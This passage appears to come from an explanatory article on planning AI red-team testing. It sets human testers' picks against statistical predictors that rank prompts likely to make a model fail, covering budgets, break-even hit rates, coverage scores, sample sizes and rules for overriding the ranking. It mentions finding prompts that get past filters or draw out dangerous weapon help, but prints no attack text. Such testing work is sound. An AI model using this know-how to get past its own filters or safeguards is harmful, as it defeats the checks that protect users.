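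Vandenhof and Law scored each method by the number of confident mistakes it found, minus a fixed amount for each action a worker took. On three sets of texts, their method scored 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than Lakkaraju and colleagues' search algorithm. That algorithm could test only existing texts, while the workers could write new ones. The researchers had also created clusters of mistakes by removing some of the training data.

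The method used a bandit algorithm to choose which rule each worker saw, but choosing rules at random worked about as well. Withholding the rules made the results much worse on two of the three sets. The program apparently helped most by showing people what the classifier had learned, rather than by directing where they looked.

A red team might notice that a chatbot recommends seeing a doctor whenever a message mentions chest pain. Testers could then apply their skill at inventing and eliciting failures by trying to write a message about chest pain that doesn't get this advice.

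### When a second opinion helps

A tester and a formula can also score the same candidates, and the team can average the scores. Suppose the formula's scores have a correlation of r₁ with the outcomes, the tester's have r₂, and the two sets have a correlation of c with each other. If both use the same scale, then

correlation of the average with outcomes = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2c)

Averaging a weaker tester's scores with a formula's helps only if the tester's mistakes differ enough from the formula's. For example, if the formula has r₁ = 0.5, the tester has r₂ = 0.3, and their scores are uncorrelated (c = 0), the average has a correlation of 0.57, which is better than the formula alone. If c is 0.28, the average does no better than the formula, and if c is 0.6, the correlation falls to 0.45.

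Studies of forecasting reach similar conclusions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can improve a combined forecast more than a stronger one who duplicates the others. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), in which people and AI models predicted how well new ventures would do, found no human–AI pair whose combined ranking beat the best AI model's. Adding weaker evaluators to strong ones generally made the results worse.

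Fitted weights can avoid most of that loss. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a simple approach in which a second model takes the person's prediction and the first model's prediction as inputs. In a red team, the tester's rating could be another input to a logistic regression. If the team has enough results to fit the regression, ratings that add nothing to the formula will get a weight close to zero.

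The same paper describes a more complex method that assumes the person's predictions are independent of the model's. Testers should record their ratings before they see the formula's ranking, because seeing it first would probably shift their ratings towards it.

### A budget of 1,000 tests

Suppose a red team has 10,000 candidate prompts, 3% of which would make the system fail, and enough money for 1,000 automated tests. Testing at random would find 30 of the 300 failures on average. A predictor with a lift of 2.5, about what Broadwater and Broadwater measured on Qwen, would find 75.

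If a test that a person chooses costs four times as much, because the tester has to read candidates and think about them, the same money buys 250 tests. To find 75 failures, the tester's picks must fail 30% of the time:

break-even hit rate = cost ratio × predictor's lift × base rate = 4 × 2.5 × 3% = 30%

That is a lift of 10, which would be hard for anyone to achieve. But the required lift depends heavily on the cost ratio. If a tester can skim the list quickly and a program runs the tests, each human choice might cost only 1.2 times as much, and a hit rate of 9% would be enough.

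A team can split its budget between the tester and the predictor, and often should, because both will presumably do best on their first picks. Suppose the system fails on 9% of the predictor's first 500 picks and 6% of its next 500, for 75 failures in all. It fails on 28% of a skilled tester's first 125 picks and 16% of the next 125, and on 10% of a weak tester's picks throughout. The testers choose only from prompts that the predictor did not pick.

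| How the team spends the money | Failures found with a skilled tester | Failures found with a weak tester |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 predictor tests | 75 | 75 |
| 250 tester tests | 55 | 25 |
| 500 predictor tests and 125 tester tests | 80 | 57.5 |
| 500 predictor tests, 100 tester tests and 100 random tests | 76 | 58 |

Given the whole budget, the skilled tester finds fewer failures than the predictor, but splitting the budget between them finds more than either does alone. To choose the split, the team should compare what the next test from each would find, not their average hit rates. Each of the tester's tests costs as much as four of the predictor's, so moving money to the tester helps only if the hit rate on the tester's next picks, divided by four, is higher than the hit rate on the picks the predictor would lose. If the predictor would lose picks with a 6% hit rate, the move helps when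 the tester's next picks have a 28% hit rate (28% ÷ 4 = 7%) but not when they have a 16% hit rate (16% ÷ 4 = 4%).

With the weak tester, dividing the test budget finds about 17 fewer failures than using the predictor alone. A team that doesn't know how good its testers are might accept a smaller loss for a round or two to find out.

### When a new kind of failure is worth more

Counting every failure equally favours the predictor, which tends to find more failures of the kinds the team already knows. A developer may learn almost nothing from the hundredth prompt that gets past a filter in the same way, but the first example of a new problem could lead to a fix for hundreds of cases.

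Suppose the predictor's 75 failures are all of familiar kinds, and a tester with 250 tests and a 10% hit rate finds 25 failures. If a repeat is worth 1 point and the first failure of a new kind is worth V, the tester matches the predictor when V reaches these values:

| New kinds among the tester's 25 failures | V at which the tester matches the predictor |
|---|---|
| 2 | 26 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 6 |

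A team that would trade 11 repeats for one new kind of failure should be indifferent between the two if the tester finds five new kinds. Because the answer depends so heavily on V, the team should choose V before seeing the results. It should also define in advance what counts as a new kind, because testers could otherwise split one problem into five.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, avoid a strict line between new and old. Their score treats each discovered failure as partly explaining the cases that resemble it:

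value = Σₓ cₓ × (similarity of x to the closest failure found so far)

The sum runs over all candidates x, and cₓ is the classifier's confidence in x. Suppose the confidence is always 1, and the list has 100 medical prompts and 100 image prompts. Each prompt has a similarity of 0.8 to a failure of its own type and 0.1 to one of the other type. The first medical failure is worth 100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.1 = 90 points. A second medical failure adds nothing, because it brings no prompt closer to a known failure. The first image failure then adds 100 × 0.7 = 70 points, because it raises each image prompt's highest similarity to a known failure from 0.1 to 0.8.

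Bansal and Weld designed this score in response to Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm, which gives every confident mistake the same reward and so keeps returning to a cluster that yields many of them. On a set of animal pictures, the first five mistakes found by the best possible policy under that reward were mostly mackerel tabbies near a cage, while Bansal and Weld's method found a more varied set. Their method also did better on all four of their data sets, but they measured this with their own coverage score, which the method was built to maximise.

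Coverage still depends on a list of candidates and a measure of similarity, and a rare failure that resembles few candidates adds little to it. That makes sense for common mistakes, but coverage would undervalue a single prompt that gets the system to give dangerous help with a weapon, unless the team weights failures by severity.

### How many tests a comparison takes

These calculations assume that the team knows the hit rates, which it usually has to estimate. To check whether a predictor beats random choice, it can run n tests chosen by each method. If the true hit rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of tests for each is

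n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The team needs about 385 tests per method, or 770 of its 1,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 3% hit rate and a 7.5% one at the usual 5% significance level.

| Hit rates to tell apart | Tests for each method |
|---|---|
| 7.5% and 30% | about 47 |
| 3% and 7.5% | about 385 |
| 7.5% and 10% | about 2,000 |

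A team can find out fairly cheaply whether a tester reaches the 30% that would justify the higher cost, but it can't tell within one test budget whether a tester is slightly better than the predictor. When the difference is that small, the team should probably choose whichever costs less.

Spreading the comparison over several rounds reduces the number of failures the team misses in each round. Replacing the predictor's last 100 picks with random ones means finding about three fewer failures per round (6% of 100 minus 3% of 100), and four rounds give the team 400 random tests. If the model changes between rounds, the team should compare the methods within each round and then combine the differences. Otherwise, a safer new version could make whichever method the team used most in that round look bad.

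### When a formula should replace the guess

The team should rank candidates with a formula instead of its own judgment when it has a list of them, has enough past results and is testing a system that hasn't changed much. The break-even hit rate shows why each condition matters.

Without a list, the formula has nothing to score, so finding unlisted harms takes people or an open-ended search.

Without past results, nobody knows whether the formula is better than random choice. If its lift is only 1, it is no better, and the tester in the budget example would need a hit rate of 12% to match it, not 30%. A rule can also do worse than random choice. Testing the shortest prompts first had a lift of 0.57 on Qwen, which would lower the break-even hit rate to about 7%.

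The number of results needed depends on the rule. Broadwater and Broadwater's ranking beat random choice on Gemma after learning from only 84 known failures, and the AUROC of Chen and colleagues' regression improved little after about 1,000 earlier cases. With a few dozen failures, a similarity rule or a table of past rates is probably a better choice than a regression with many inputs. With fewer still, testers can name the cues and weight them equally in a spreadsheet.

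A change to the system can also eliminate the formula's lift. To check for this after an update, a team can rerun the formula's top 100 candidates along with some random ones. If the top 100 failed 9% of the time before the update and nothing has changed, the chance of three or fewer failures is only about 2%. The random tests are necessary because the top 100 may also fail less often if the whole model has become safer, in which case the ranking could still be good.

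For a new system with no data, people should choose most of the first tests. Random tests should also start immediately, but they find failures slowly. At a 3% failure rate, 385 random tests would find only about 12. The failures testers find can help train the first formula as long as the team records which tests people chose, because a formula fitted only to testers' picks may reflect the testers' habits.

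Even when all three conditions hold, testers may have information that the formula doesn't use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates cases where a person and a model have the same information, which was Meehl's question, from cases where their information differs. When it differs and the person makes the final decision, the paper suggests using past outcomes to find where each does better. A red team might find that its testers do better than the formula on long agent tasks but not on short prompts, and divide the budget accordingly.

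### Rules for overriding the formula

Testers will sometimes want to depart from the ranking. They may know a decisive fact the ranking omits, as in Meehl's broken-leg case, or they may prefer their own picks, as Boston's inspectors seem to have done.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied such overrides among 259,571 people under US federal supervision. Probation officers scored each person on 15 risk factors, and the total put the person in one of four risk levels. Officers could change the level, and did so for 10.6% of people, nearly always raising it. The changed levels predicted new arrests less accurately than the original ones.

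This happened even though official policy said that overrides should be rare, a supervisor had to approve each one, and officers had to justify any that did not fall under a standing category, such as sex offences. Justification and approval are evidently not enough to make overrides accurate. However, nearly half of the overrides were for sex offences, where some officers may have worried more about how serious a new crime would be than about how likely it was. Closer supervision of offenders may also have prevented some arrests, which would make correct overrides look mistaken.

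A group's average can hide a few skilled people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Banning overrides would lose what those judges know, but if every judge could override freely, most would make the decisions worse.

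A red team can deal with this by logging, capping and scoring overrides. Before testing, the tester writes down the candidate they want to add, the one it replaces, the reason, and how likely they think each candidate is to fail. The tester should also note whether the reason is a fact that someone can check, such as a new safety filter, or a general impression. If the same fact keeps coming up, the team can add it to the formula so that testers no longer need to override for it.

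Capping the number of overrides limits how many failures the team can miss because of them. If testers can replace only the predictor's last 100 picks, 6% of which expose failures, replacing them all loses six failures on average if the overrides find nothing, and yields a net gain of 14 if a fifth of them expose failures. When a fact affects the whole list, such as the model having been replaced, the team needs a new ranking rather than thousands of individual exceptions.

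To score the swaps, the team runs both candidates in each one, with the same number of attempts and a grader who doesn't know which candidate the tester added. If 12 of 100 added candidates fail and 8 of the 100 they replaced do, the tester's lead of four could easily be luck. It would take about 180 swaps to distinguish a tester whose additions fail 15% of the time from a formula whose replaced picks fail 6% of the time. That is two rounds at the cap if one tester makes nearly all the swaps. The extra tests cost money, so a team with a small budget could run a random half of the replaced candidates and wait longer for an answer.

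Testers whose overrides keep beating the formula should get a higher cap, and those who do no better than chance should get a lower one. If a team scores 20 testers who have no special skill, about one will probably have a significantly good or bad record by luck. The team should therefore confirm a tester's good record in another round before giving them more of the budget.
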